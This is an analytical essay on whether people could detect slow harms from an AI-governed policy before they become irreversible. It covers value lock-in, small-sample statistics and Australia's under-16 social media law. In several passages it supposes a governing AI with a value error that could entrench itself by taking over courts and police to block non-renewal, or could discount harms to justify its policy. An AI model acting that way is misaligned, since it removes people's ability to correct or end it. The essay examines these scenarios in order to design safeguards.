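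If the government has a 10 percent chance of losing control in each period, however long the period is, it has about a 35 percent chance of keeping control through ten periods. Each period is twice as long as the one before, so ten add up to more than 10,000 years. But the chance of never losing control is zero, because the same risk recurs in every period without end. If the government also halves the risk each period, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, that chance rises to about 81 percent. These risks are invented, but they show that escape velocity depends on the risk falling from one period to the next, not only on the periods getting longer.

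For the timing condition, this means that people may not be able to tell when they pass the point of no return. MacAskill suggests that it could come well before the technology for permanent control exists, since a government that is secure for now can wait for it. Similarly, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a group that doesn't yet know what it wants to lock in might begin by making society stable in other ways and become surer of its values over hundreds of years, without ever deciding on a particular day to fix them. If the AI's authority expired unless people renewed it, there would at least be set dates for deciding whether to continue it.

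### Doubts about lock-in

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a series arguing that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might allow societies to stay the same for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he then listed the claim about unchanging societies as one of the weakest parts of the series and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

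Karnofsky thinks technology could remove most of the usual causes of change, including ageing, the turnover of generations, natural disasters and the limits on what a government can monitor. He is least sure about competition between societies, since a government with total control at home could still be attacked from abroad. He suggests this threat might also end if the first country to automate science gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead, if the great powers divided up space between them, or if settlements in space were easy to defend. He calls all of this a serious possibility but is far from confident in it.

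In his view, continuing competition could also close off the future, by filling the galaxy with whichever beings are the most aggressive and hardest-working. Values would then narrow without anyone having chosen them, and no ruler could stop the process.

Robin Hanson's objections are more fundamental. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argues that immortality produces neither stable values nor world domination. Firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't die either, but it "consistently rots". He also finds it easy to imagine a world where many immortals compete and none dominates. Hanson thinks only one scenario in the book might lead to a takeover, where a single AI very quickly surpasses all of humanity, and he has long doubted that this will happen.

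Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman partly explain how an institution that runs on AI could stay stable. A firm changes because its staff leave and its managers learn new habits, and it can't bring back its founder as he was on the first day. An institution that runs on AI could restore the AI it started with. The comparison with software is harder to dismiss. Old programs usually fail because everything around them changes, and an AI that had to keep restarting from an old copy might get steadily worse at running a changing society. The institution could avoid this by preventing society from changing, but then it would have to control far more than itself.

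The argument about domination in MacAskill's later essay relies less on a sudden takeover. He suggests that countries could use AI to enforce binding treaties, or each lock in their own values at home. He still expects that rapid progress in AI would leave one country or alliance far more powerful than the rest.

In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, the philosopher Schliesser (2022) criticizes the assumption that most great powers would agree to create a dominant institution. He argues that this would take something close to world peace, which he considers utopian to expect while climate change puts countries under growing stress. He also doubts that technology naturally makes values more alike, since the invention of writing greatly increased the variety of ideas. He would rather ask which institutions keep a society's values diverse, a question he thinks MacAskill neglects.

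Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that AI could make agreement easier, because rival states could jointly design a system to enforce a compromise. Conquest could also lead to lock-in, without any agreement. But neither possibility shows that lock-in is probable, and Schliesser's objection is a good reason not to treat it as the default outcome.

These doubts matter less for a governing AI than for the world in general. The critics mostly question how anyone would gain enough power to impose fixed values everywhere, but people who entrust an AI with running their civilisation have already given it much of that power. A value error can also defeat the safeguard without lasting millions of years. In the digital companions example, the policy only has to stay in place until the point of no return in year 25.

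Hanson's point about unstable values still applies, but it isn't very reassuring, because an AI whose values drifted might lose its original error and acquire another. He also warns that a central power strong enough to limit competition and give people time to reflect on their values could itself cause lock-in. A body with the power to keep communities different would carry the same risk. Hanson has also suggested that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find better ways to adapt their cultures than mass death and fragmentation. A collapse would end a bad policy, but most people would consider it too harmful to use as a safeguard.

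### Could lock-in come before a slow harm is visible?

Karnofsky and *AGI and Lock-in* argue that lock-in becomes more likely as time passes, because an open society can close at any time and may then never reopen. This argument doesn't show how likely lock-in is in the next few decades. If the chance of lock-in were 0.1 percent every year, the cumulative chance would be 63 percent after 1,000 years but only about 3 percent after 33 years, the time needed to detect and end the companions policy. The yearly risk would have to be about 2 percent for lock-in to have an even chance of happening before the policy ended.

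MacAskill thinks the risk could be that high for a while because he expects AI to drive very rapid technological progress, with the tools for lasting control arriving within years or decades of one another. In a summary of his essay, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, he put the chance that such an "intelligence explosion" would start within ten years at more than one in three. That is a personal estimate, and an explosion could begin without leading to lock-in. But if he is roughly right about the speed, control could become permanent in less than about twenty years.

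AI might also speed up detection by finding patterns that human researchers miss, but it could not make a newborn reach adulthood any sooner.

Suppose people give the governing AI authority for 10 years, then renew it for 20 and then for 40, as in MacAskill's doubling periods. They decide on the first renewal in year 10, when homes are calm and the oldest children with companions are only ten. All the evidence would then be in the AI's favour, so it wouldn't have to hide anything to win the vote. The harm becomes measurable in year 20, researchers confirm it in year 28, and the next renewal is due in year 30. That vote comes five years too late, because since year 25 too few people have known how to raise a child without a companion. The AI may also have used its 20-year term to make it impractical to refuse renewal, perhaps by taking over the courts and the police.

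## How much can a handful of communities prove?

The companions example allowed researchers eight years to distinguish the harm from ordinary differences between towns. But twelve towns may not provide enough information to do that, however long researchers study them.

### Why the community is the unit that counts

Suppose researchers interview every adult in two towns of a million adults each, one with digital companions and one without. If the town with companions has also lost its largest employer, the researchers can't separate the effect of the companions from the effect of that loss without studying more towns.

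Medical researchers face the same problem when they give a treatment to whole villages or clinics. They describe how alike people in the same community are with a number called the intracluster correlation, ρ. It is the share of all the variation between people that comes from differences between their communities. At ρ = 0 neighbours are no more alike than strangers, and at ρ = 1 everyone in a community gives the same answer. For *k* communities of *m* people each, the effective sample size is

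*km* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

This is the number of unrelated people who would give an equally precise average. With ten communities of a million people each and ρ = 0.05, it is 10,000,000 ÷ 50,001, or about 200. Interviewing only a thousand people in each community would give 196, so the other 9,990,000 interviews add only about four. However large a community is, it never counts for more than 1/ρ people, which here is 20, so an eleventh community would add about 20.

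A value of 0.05 is within the range of 0.01 to 0.10 that *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives as typical for hospitals and teaching programmes. Self-governing towns might differ from one another more than hospitals do.

In *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials with a fixed number of clusters* (2011), Hemming, Girling and colleagues work through a real case from the English West Midlands. Health officials wanted to know whether lay support workers could raise the share of mothers still breastfeeding after six weeks from 40 to 50 percent. The region had 40 midwifery teams, 20 for each side of the trial. If researchers could have assigned women individually, they would have needed 385 on each side for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of that size. Assigning whole teams would have required 22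 women per team if ρ, the correlation between outcomes within a team, was 0.005. But similar trials had found values of ρ as high as 0.07, and at that value no number of women per team would give the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point increase. The smallest increase it could then reliably detect was 12 points, which required 189 women per team.

This result rests on a check that the number of communities on each side is greater than ρ times the number of people an ordinary trial would need on each side. Suppose that 37 percent of adults help run a club or council in towns without companions and 30 percent do so in towns with them. Detecting that difference takes about 700 unrelated adults on each side. At ρ = 0.05, that means at least 36 towns on each side, and the imaginary federation has twelve in all. Comparing how much each town has changed, as in the first section, removes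 the permanent differences between towns and so lowers ρ. If ρ fell to 0.01, eight towns on each side could be enough, but that is sixteen in all, still four more than the federation has.

Real harms can be too small for this kind of comparison to detect. According to *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, five communities on each side can't give 80 percent power to detect an effect of half a standard deviation, or about 7.5 points on an intelligence test, if ρ is above 0.079. In Needleman's study, children with high lead levels scored about 4.5 points lower. By the same formula, five communities on each side could not reliably detect a loss of that size if ρ was above about 0.03.

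### The permutation test

The formula for effective sample size needs an estimate of ρ, which is hard to get from a few communities. A permutation test avoids this by calculating how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed.

Suppose three towns with companions lost 10, 9 and 8 points of civic participation, while three towns without them lost 5, 3 and 1. The average losses are 9 and 3, a gap of 6 points. If the companions had no effect, each town would have lost the same amount with or without them, so relabelling the towns would not change their losses. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six towns to label "companions". Researchers calculate the gap for each and count how many are at least as large as the real one. Only the real labelling gives a gap that large, so the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. By convention, many researchers call a result statistically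 significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less.

Suppose the three companion towns had lost 50, 49 and 48 points. The p-value would still be 1/20, because there are only 20 labellings. The number of communities limits how low the p-value can go, however bad the harm. With *N* communities and *a* adopters, the number of labellings is *N*! ÷ (*a*! × (*N* − *a*)!).

| Adopters | Others | Possible labellings | Smallest one-sided p-value |
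|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 12 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 19 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 21 | 253 | 0.004 |
| 6 | 6 | 924 | 0.0011 |
| 7 | 7 | 3,432 | 0.0003 |

These p-values are one-sided, so they count only gaps in the harmful direction. Counting gaps in both directions would double the lowest possible p-value when adopters and non-adopters are equal in number. In *Randomization Inference for Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters*, MacKinnon and Webb (2020) regard two adopters among 23 groups as workable and three among six as unworkable. If only one town in the federation of twelve adopted the companions, the harm could never be statistically significant on this test, however severe it was.

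The test also assumes that every labelling was equally likely. Random assignment would make that true, but towns usually choose their own policies, and a town with failing clubs might be the most eager to try something new. MacKinnon and Webb add that the simplest version of the test can mislead when the adopters are much larger or smaller than the other communities. Averages from small towns vary more, so a small adopter can look unusual by chance.

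### When only one community has adopted

Standard statistical tests give much smaller p-values with a single adopter, but those p-values are usually wrong. *Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025) reports a simulation in which one unit received a treatment that had no effect and 100 others received no treatment. A common test that should have raised a false alarm 5 percent of the time raised one 84 percent of the time. With five treated units, the rate was still 15 percent.

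The test fails because it estimates how much adopters vary by comparing them with their own average. When only one town adopts, its result is the average, so the estimated variation is zero and the test allows for almost no luck in that result.

Methods that work with one adopter have to get the missing information elsewhere, and Alvarez and colleagues describe two main sources. Researchers can look at how much the other communities vary, which assumes that chance affects the adopter to a similar degree, or at the adopter's own history, which assumes that its ups and downs would have continued in the same way. Neither source shows how much the policy's effect might vary, since no other community has tried it.

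Hagemann's *Inference with a Single Treated Cluster* shows how much can be concluded under such assumptions. His test measures how far each community is from the average of the non-adopters, shrinks the adopter's distance by a set fraction, and checks whether it is still the largest. With 20 non-adopters, and an adopter whose results might naturally vary up to twice as much as theirs, the fraction for a 5 percent test is about one half, so the adopter's distance must be about twice that of any other community. The test can reach the 5 percent level with 15 non-adopters and the 1 percent level with 20.

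With twenty non-adopters and one adopter, shuffling labels can't give a p-value below 1/21. Hagemann's test can, because it uses the size of the gap as well as its rank. But researchers have to assume that the communities are independent and that their averages roughly follow a bell curve. They must also decide how much more variable the adopter might be than the non-adopters, which they can't learn from one town. Hagemann suggests reporting how large that figure can get before the result stops being significant, so that readers can judge for themselves.

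### Building a comparison town from several others

When no single community is similar enough to the adopter, the synthetic control method combines several. Researchers choose non-negative weights that add up to one, so that the weighted average of the other communities follows the adopter as closely as possible before the policy begins. For example, a coastal town with a university might resemble a mix of one fishing port, weighted at 60 percent, and one college town, weighted at 40 percent. The gap between the real town and this mix after the policy starts is the estimated effect.

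In a well-known application, researchers studied Proposition 99, a 1988 California law that raised cigarette taxes. They had data for 39 states, including 19 years from before the change, and built a synthetic California out of the other 38. To check whether the later gap between the real and synthetic California could be luck, they ran a placebo test in which they pretended that each of the other states had passed the law, built a synthetic version of that state, and measured its gap too. California's gap stood out most, which gave a p-value of 0.026. Lei and Sudijono (2025), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, point out that this is 1/39, the lowest value the test could give. The study that introduced the method, on terrorism in the Basque Country, had only 17 regions, so its placebo test could not have given a p-value below 1/17, or about 0.06.

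Lei and Sudijono propose leaving out two units at a time instead of one, which produces many more comparisons from the same data because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of units. For California, their p-value is 0.024, hardly different from the original. Their method has a greater advantage in small samples. In simulations with 30 states and a 2 percent threshold, the exact placebo test could detect nothing, while theirs detected large effects and kept the false alarm rate below the threshold on average. They can't guarantee a rate below the threshold for every dataset, but they show that no test of the ordinary kind could both guarantee this and detect anything with so few units.

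Synthetic control uses a weighted average of other communities to better estimate what would have happened otherwise, but it doesn't increase the number of communities. If the average combines two towns and both take up companions, it is no longer a comparison group.

### Watching a hundred outcomes at once

If people knew which harm to expect, they could test for only that one. A value error makes the harm hard to predict, because the AI may be damaging something its values gave it no reason to measure. So it makes sense to track many things, such as friendships, sleep, club membership and how well adults cope with bad news.

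Measuring more outcomes raises the chance of a false alarm. If a harmless policy has 100 independent outcomes, each tested at the 0.05 level, about five will look harmful by chance. The probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the overall probability of a false alarm to 5 percent, an outcome would count as harmful only if its p-value were 0.0005 or less.

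Six adopters against six others can't meet this standard, since their smallest possible p-value is 1/924, or about 0.0011. Seven against seven can, with a p-value of 1/3,432, or about 0.0003, but only if every adopter does worse than every non-adopter. If one town with companions did slightly better than one town without them, swapping their labels would give a larger gap. The p-value would then double to about 0.0006, and the result would miss the threshold. With only one adopter, the permutation test would need 2,000 communities.

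The correction is stricter than necessary when outcomes are correlated, as club membership and council attendance probably are. Researchers can combine related measurements into one index, or name a few main outcomes in advance and treat the rest as leads for further study. Both methods require someone to guess roughly where the harm will be. Retesting the same outcomes every year adds more chances for a false alarm.

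### Disasters that have not happened yet

Some harms are rare events, such as a famine or a violent breakdown of order. A community may go decades without one even when a policy has made it much more likely.

Drug researchers use the "rule of three" in this situation. If none of *n* patients suffers a particular side effect, the risk could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 and warns against concluding from zero cases that a treatment is harmless. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators also use it.

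The rule comes from asking how large the risk could be before a record with no disasters became surprising. If the yearly risk in each community is *p*, the chance of no disaster in 300 community-years is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.01. Twelve towns that have lived with a policy for 25 years without a disaster provide 300 community-years of evidence, so the yearly risk per town could still be about 1 percent. At that rate, a town would have a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster within a century.

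Even this may be too reassuring. If only one town had adopted the policy, its 25-year record could not rule out a yearly risk as high as about 11 percent. If the danger began only after 20 years, the first 20 years in each town would provide no evidence about it. Twelve towns would then have 60 useful community-years, and the upper limit on the yearly risk would be about 5 percent.

The calculation also assumes that disasters would strike the towns separately. If all the companions depended on the same software, and one fault would disable them everywhere on the same day, twelve towns would provide 25 years of evidence about that fault, the same as one town.

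### Galton's problem

Communities can also fail to be separate cases because they share a history. Francis Galton, a Victorian scientist, objected to studies that counted societies with similar customs as independent evidence. *Parasites and politics* summarises his point that customs from a common source are duplicates of one original. If settlers from one parent town with weak councils founded all six companion towns, poor civic participation in the six might show only that the parent town had it first.

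The formula for effective sample size applies to related communities as well as related people. If the federation consists of four families of three sister towns, and the correlation within each family is 0.5, the twelve towns provide as much information as 12 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.5), or six, independent ones. Relatedness can weaken the permutation test much more. Suppose sister towns always adopt policies together and two of the four families have companions. Researchers can then shuffle only whole families, and there are six ways to choose two out of four, so the smallest possible p-value rises from 1/924 to 1/6.

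The problem also affects the methods for few adopters. Ferman's *Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Units and Spatial Correlation* (2020) considers adopters exposed to the same shocks, such as neighbouring towns that sell to the same market. Averaging two unrelated towns halves the variance that comes from luck. If two towns' luck has a correlation of 0.5, averaging removes only a quarter of that variance, so a test that assumes independence will understate the uncertainty. Ferman's most cautious remedy is to treat all the adopters as if they shared exactly the same luck, which prevents false alarms but can also hide real harms.

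In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) simulated 236 nations in which two characteristics had no effect on each other, but neighbouring nations tended to be alike in both. When the resemblance was strong, ordinary analysis found a false connection between the characteristics in up to 77 percent of simulations, compared with 36 percent when the resemblance came from shared cultural ancestry rather than geographic closeness.

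Claessens and colleagues then reanalysed 12 published connections between national characteristics. After they allowed for geography and language, six of the 12 were compatible with no connection. They don't claim to have refuted those studies, because they mostly repeated each study's simplest analysis without its other controls.

Corrections can also make real connections harder to detect. In the simulations, one method that accounted for the average conditions within 2,000 kilometres of each nation brought false alarms down to 6 percent, but it had less than an 80 percent chance of detecting a real connection of moderate strength. Other methods detected real connections more often but produced more false alarms.

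### Kelly's critique of persistence studies

Melissa Dell's study of the Peruvian mita is what economists call a persistence study, which links present conditions in a place to events there centuries ago. The economist Morgan Kelly has argued that in many such studies, what looks like the influence of history is the resemblance between neighbouring places.

Persistence studies often report t-statistics of 4 or 5, well above the threshold of about 2 at which researchers usually call a result significant. A t-statistic is the size of an estimate divided by its estimated uncertainty. Kelly's explanation is that nearby places resemble each other, so researchers have far fewer independent cases than they think and underestimate the uncertainty.

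In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) simulated 250 imaginary towns scattered over a map. They gave each town unrelated "historical" and "modern" values, but made nearby towns similar in each. Without a correction for this similarity, 38 percent of simulations produced a t-statistic above 2, and 8 percent produced one above 4.

They then applied their corrections to a leading result from each of 30 persistence studies. Only two remained significant at the 5 percent level, and two more at the 10 percent level. In two-thirds of the studies, the effect went in the opposite direction in at least one region. In the earlier *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly checked 25 studies for broad geographical trends, such as the difference between northern and southern Italy, and found that accounting for them typically cut the estimated effects by more than half.

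Some researchers have replied that an existing correction, which Conley himself devised, is enough. But in simulations by Claessens and colleagues, it still left a false alarm rate of 40 percent or more when neighbours strongly resembled each other. Müller and Watson (2024), in *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression*, also found that standard corrections can fail, and studied ways to remove the shared pattern before testing for a connection. Hans-Joachim Voth, who co-wrote a well-known persistence study on medieval pogroms and Nazism, and two colleagues have since released software that makes these methods easier to use. They describe it in *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis* (2026).

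A better defence of persistence studies is that strict corrections can miss real effects. Conley and Kelly usually divide the map into only four large regions when they estimate uncertainty, and it is hard to prove anything with four cases. They accept that a result that loses significance after correction may still be true. They write that history may matter as much as its proponents say or hardly at all, and that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

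Dell's study is partly protected because it doesn't rely on places scattered across a continent. But districts on the same side of the boundary may still share more than the mita, so she had less independent evidence than the number of households suggests. A federation that kept its comparison group for two centuries would have the same problem.

### Acting on weaker evidence

A statistically nonsignificant result doesn't show that a policy is safe. Suppose people think there is a 20 percent chance that the companions are harmful, and a study has only 20 percent power to detect the harm. A nonsignificant result would occur 80 percent of the time if the companions are harmful and 95 percent of the time if they are harmless, so it should lower their estimate only from 20 to about 17 percent.

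A few cases are also sometimes enough to reveal a harm. Herbst and his colleagues linked DES to cancer by studying only 40 women. In seven of their eight matched groups, the patient was the only one of the five women whose mother had taken the drug. If DES had been irrelevant, the chance of that would have been (1/5)⁷, or one in 78,125. This evidence was far stronger than fourteen towns could provide, because doctors at the same hospital had prescribed the drug to some mothers and not to others. When a policy covers a whole town, this comparison is possible only if some families can decline the policy.

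Knowing how a harm works can also make up for having few communities to compare. Thalidomide is harmful only during a short stretch of pregnancy, so a doctor who knows when a mother took it can check whether the timing fits. With the companions, anyone who noticed that children never had to settle a quarrel would have reason to expect trouble later, even before comparing any towns.

Bayes' rule can combine such knowledge with a weak comparison. Suppose the one companion town ends up with the worst civic participation of all twelve. If companions are harmless, the chance of this is 1/12, which isn't significant by the usual convention. Suppose the chance is 60 percent if they are harmful, or 7.2 times as high. The result should then raise a 20 percent suspicion of harm to about 64 percent, and a 1 percent suspicion to about 7 percent.

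Whether 7 percent is enough to act on depends on how bad each mistake would be. If *C* is how bad it is to end a harmless policy and *L* is how bad it is to keep a harmful one, ending the policy is better on average when the chance of harm is above *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*). When the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If missing the harm is 19 times as bad, because nobody can repair it afterwards, the threshold is 5 percent, and even the person who began at 1 percent should want the companions removed.

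This reasoning is easy to abuse. Almost anyone can imagine an irreversible harm from a policy they dislike, and a federation that acted on every suspicion would give up many good policies. Ending a policy can also cause permanent losses. If the companions prevented suicides, for example, removing them would lead to more deaths. People therefore need evidence for their suspicions and have to consider the irreversible losses from ending a policy as well as from keeping it.

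They also have to decide whose suspicions to use, and whose judgment of how bad each outcome would be. A governing AI with a value error might put *L* close to zero. Its own figures would then justify keeping the companions even if it were certain of their effects.

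## What happens when a policy spreads before its results are known?

A comparison group can disappear while researchers are still collecting their first data. This may be happening with Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. No AI chose this policy, but it is meant to change how children grow up, its effects will take years to judge, and other governments began adopting similar rules within months.

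### Australia's law and its first results

CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges* traces the law to Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, who planned restrictions for his own small state. The national government quickly took up the idea with support from both main parties. If South Australia had acted alone, researchers could have compared its children with those in the other states, the most natural comparison group because they use the same platforms and live under the same national government.

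Since 10 December 2025, platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat have had to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that don't comply risk large fines, but children and parents face no penalties. Children can still view some public content without an account.

The eSafety Commissioner, the regulator that enforces the law, is also running a two-year evaluation of it with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. According to *Early days, early insights* (eSafety Commissioner, 2026), the researchers surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, and a parent of each, shortly before the law took effect. They planned further surveys after three, six, 12 and 24 months. The three-month results cover 803 children under 16, because the researchers questioned only part of the sample then and left out anyone who had turned 16.

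The share of these children with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent. Half of those who still had an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. The share who thought most children their age used social media fell from 85.1 to 74.0 percent. The share of parents unaware that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3 percent before the law to 33.3 percent three months later. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing.

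These figures compare the same children before and after the law, with no comparison group. Children usually open more accounts as they get older, so the law's effect on accounts may have been larger than ten points. The government had also been advertising the law since October, so some children may have closed their accounts before the first survey. The two surveys fell at different times of the school year, which could have raised or lowered the figures. The eSafety Commissioner doesn't claim to know yet whether the law will achieve its aims, because platforms had not done enough to create the conditions for it to work.

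Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, looked for a comparison group inside Australia by following 408 adolescents and comparing those just under 16 with those just over. Someone aged fifteen years and eleven months should be much like someone two months older, except that the law restricts only the younger one. A sudden jump in social media use at the sixteenth birthday would be evidence that the law had an effect. This method is called a regression discontinuity design.

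Only 87 of the 408 were close enough to that birthday for the analysis of daily use. The estimated effect was −5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −92 to +83, which is compatible with the law having nearly ended daily use or greatly increased it. Barnes and colleagues call their study underpowered. They had planned for about 450 participants, enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as 90 versus 45 percent.

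A cruder comparison of their figures gives different results depending on which platforms are counted. Daily use of any social media fell from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80 to 89 percent among those aged 16 and over. Subtracting the older group's change from the younger group's gives an apparent effect of −18 points. Daily use of the restricted platforms fell from 77 to 65 percent in the younger group and from 89 to 85 percent in the older one, which gives an apparent effect of −8 points. The older group had only 100 members, so chance could account for much of either result.

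A larger study at the age limit would have another weakness. Today's 16-year-olds spent their early teens with social media, but in ten years nearly all Australians of that age will have grown up under the law. Comparing them with 15-year-olds might still show what happens when people first get accounts, but not what growing up without accounts does to them. To learn that, researchers would have to compare Australians born in different years, or Australians with people in countries that have no such law.

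Both groups of researchers expect the law's full effects to take time to appear. Barnes and colleagues think the law may most benefit children who have not yet started using social media, and its full effects may not be evident for a decade. Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, said the true impact would probably be "generational" (Medianet, 2026).

### How supporters read the results

Malinauskas told CBS News he had always known children would find ways around the law, but that they were using social media less than they would have without it. He also wanted to reach children before they were hooked. On this view, a fall of about a fifth in the number of children with accounts is a reasonable start, and poor enforcement is a reason to enforce the law better. Barnes and colleagues mention some support for this. Use of pornography sites fell by 30 to 50 percent after Britain required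 age checks. In their own study, more of the adolescents said they now spent more time outdoors than said they spent less.

The law is also popular. Pew Research Center's *What Do Australians Think About Social Media Restrictions for Kids?* (2026) found that 82 percent of Australian adults support restricting children's access to social media. The survey took place in the spring, and the government has since doubled the maximum fine for companies that don't comply.

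The supporters' argument is a good reply to anyone who says the law has already failed. But showing what children would have done without the law requires a comparison group, and the early studies hardly had one. The law's popularity doesn't show that it works either, since people can support a policy because they like its aim.

Poor compliance also makes the law's effects on wellbeing harder to detect. If the law removes accounts from 10 percent of children, the average change in wellbeing across all children is only a tenth of the change in those who lost accounts. Researchers would then need about 100 times as many children to detect the effect as they would if every child had lost their account, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect's size. The dilution could be worse, since Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia’s Social Media Ban* reports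 that the share of children on social media fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent when use without an account is included. It could also be milder, because children who keep their accounts may still benefit if their friends are online less.

### Other countries did not wait

On 12 July 2026, seven months after the Australian law took effect, the news agency AFP counted more than 20 countries with similar measures in force or planned. Khaleej Times' *From UAE to Turkey* (2026) lists five countries with rules in force: Australia, Brazil, China, Indonesia and Malaysia. Pew Research Center counted seven as of 1 October. Turkey's rules followed on 1 November, according to LB.ua's *Італія планує обмежити доступ підлітків до соцмереж* (2026). The totals differ partly because bans on accounts and limits on screen time are both restrictions, and it isn't obvious which to count.

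Not all of these countries were copying Australia. China has restricted children's time online in stages since 2019, and many governments were responding to the same worries. But none of them could have acted on the Australian law's long-term results. Brazil and Indonesia introduced their rules in March, while Australian researchers were still doing their three-month surveys. Britain announced its plan on 15 June, just over a week before Barnes and colleagues published their study.

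The laws still differ in ways that researchers could use. The table shows how some of them stood in mid-November 2026.

| Country | Main rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | No accounts under 16 | In force since December 2025 |
| Brazil | Platforms must link accounts of under-16s to a parent's | In force since March 2026 |
| Indonesia | No social media under 16 | In force since March 2026 |
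| Malaysia | No accounts on major platforms under 16 | In force since June 2026 |
| Turkey | No new accounts under 15; tighter settings from 15 to 17 | In force since 1 November 2026 |
| Greece | No social media under 15 | Due on 1 January 2027 |
| Italy | No accounts under 13; from 13 to 15 only with a link to a parent's account | Parliament expected to approve it by the end of 2026 |
| Britain | No social media under 16 | Planned for spring 2027 |
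| France | No social media under 15 | Struck down by the Constitutional Council in August 2026 |

A 15-year-old will be able to have an account in Greece but not in Australia, so comparing the two countries might show what difference one year makes. Brazil could help show whether a parent's involvement works as well as a ban. France, which tried and failed to adopt a ban, may be an especially useful comparison for neighbours that adopt one, because its politicians had similar worries.

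As with the towns that had different brands of digital companion, these comparisons cannot reveal the effects of anything the laws share. For example, Australia, Turkey, Greece and Italy would all keep a ten-year-old from having an account.

The European Union may soon reduce the variety among national policies. On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed the EU Kids Act, which would set common rules for all member states, according to Главком's *Діти і соцмережі*. National governments could still enforce the rules differently, but a single law could remove up to 27 countries from the comparison group at once.

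Social media spread almost everywhere before anyone knew how it affected children, so researchers had few places without it to study. As one of the first countries to restrict children's access, Australia may give researchers a comparison again. That benefit lasts only while other countries, preferably similar ones, don't restrict access too.

### The arithmetic of disappearing comparisons

Suppose that one of twenty communities has adopted a policy and each of the other 19 adopts it at a constant rate of 10 percent a year. The average number still without it after *t* years is

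19 × e^(−0.1*t*)

This gives an average of about 7 communities still holding out after 10 years and 1.6 after 25. Each of the 19 has about an 8 percent chance of holding out for 25 years, so if they decide independently, there is about a 20 percent chance that none of them does.

The actual rate for social media laws is lower so far. Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Turkey, about 2 percent of the world's countries, brought in theirs during the 11 months after Australia. This count excludes China, which is on AFP's list, because its rules are older than Australia's. At 2 percent a year, 11 or 12 of the 19 communities would still be available for comparison after 25 years.

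But adoption often speeds up as a policy becomes normal. Suppose instead that the yearly rate is half the share of communities that have already adopted. With one adopter in twenty, the rate starts at 2.5 percent, close to the figure for social media laws. If the rate stayed constant, about 15 of the 19 communities without the policy would still be without it after ten years, but because it rises with each new adopter, only about two are. A slow first year is therefore weak evidence that the comparison group will last.

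The average also doesn't show which communities remain without the policy. Some of the countries planning bans resemble Australia, with similar incomes and good surveys of their children. If these countries all adopt bans, researchers may still have more than a hundred countries without one, but most will differ from Australia in many other ways that affect children. The last communities to resist a policy are often unusual, and whatever made them resist can also affect the outcome.

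### What staggered adoption can still reveal

When communities adopt the same policy at different dates, which researchers call staggered adoption, the late adopters can stand in for non-adopters even after they adopt it, until the policy begins to harm them too.

The harm from the digital companions can be measured after 20 years, when the first children to have them are adults. A town that adopted them ten years ago has no such adults yet, so researchers can still use it to see how well people who settled their own quarrels as children run a council, as long as the companions haven't affected older residents in some other way.

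If the latency is the same everywhere, two towns' outcomes differ for as long as the gap between their adoption dates. In the original example, that gap was at most two years, but researchers needed eight. The other towns would have needed to wait only eight years before adopting the companions, not the full 28 years until detection.

Here are the twenty communities again, with a constant adoption rate of 10 percent a year and a latency of 20 years. The figures are rounded averages, so some rows don't add up to exactly 20.

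| Years since the first adoption | Not adopted | Adopted, harm not yet begun | Harm begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 13.0 | 0 |
| 20 | 2.6 | 16.4 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| 28 | 1.2 | 7.4 | 11.5 |
| 30 | 0.9 | 6.0 | 13.0 |

In year 28, researchers can compare 11 or 12 harmed communities with eight or nine unharmed ones. A permutation test has many more possible labellings with these groups than with one adopter and 19 others. The evidence is good by then, but about 19 of the 20 communities have already adopted the companions.

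For some towns the warning still comes in time. Suppose ending the policy takes another five years, until year 33, and each town passes its own point of no return 25 years after it adopts. On average, eight or nine of the twenty towns then avoid permanent harm, because they adopted after year 8 or never adopted. This may be too optimistic, because the late adopters' deadline could depend on the other towns. If people in a town forget how to raise a child without a companion, they can relearn it only while somebody elsewhere remembers.

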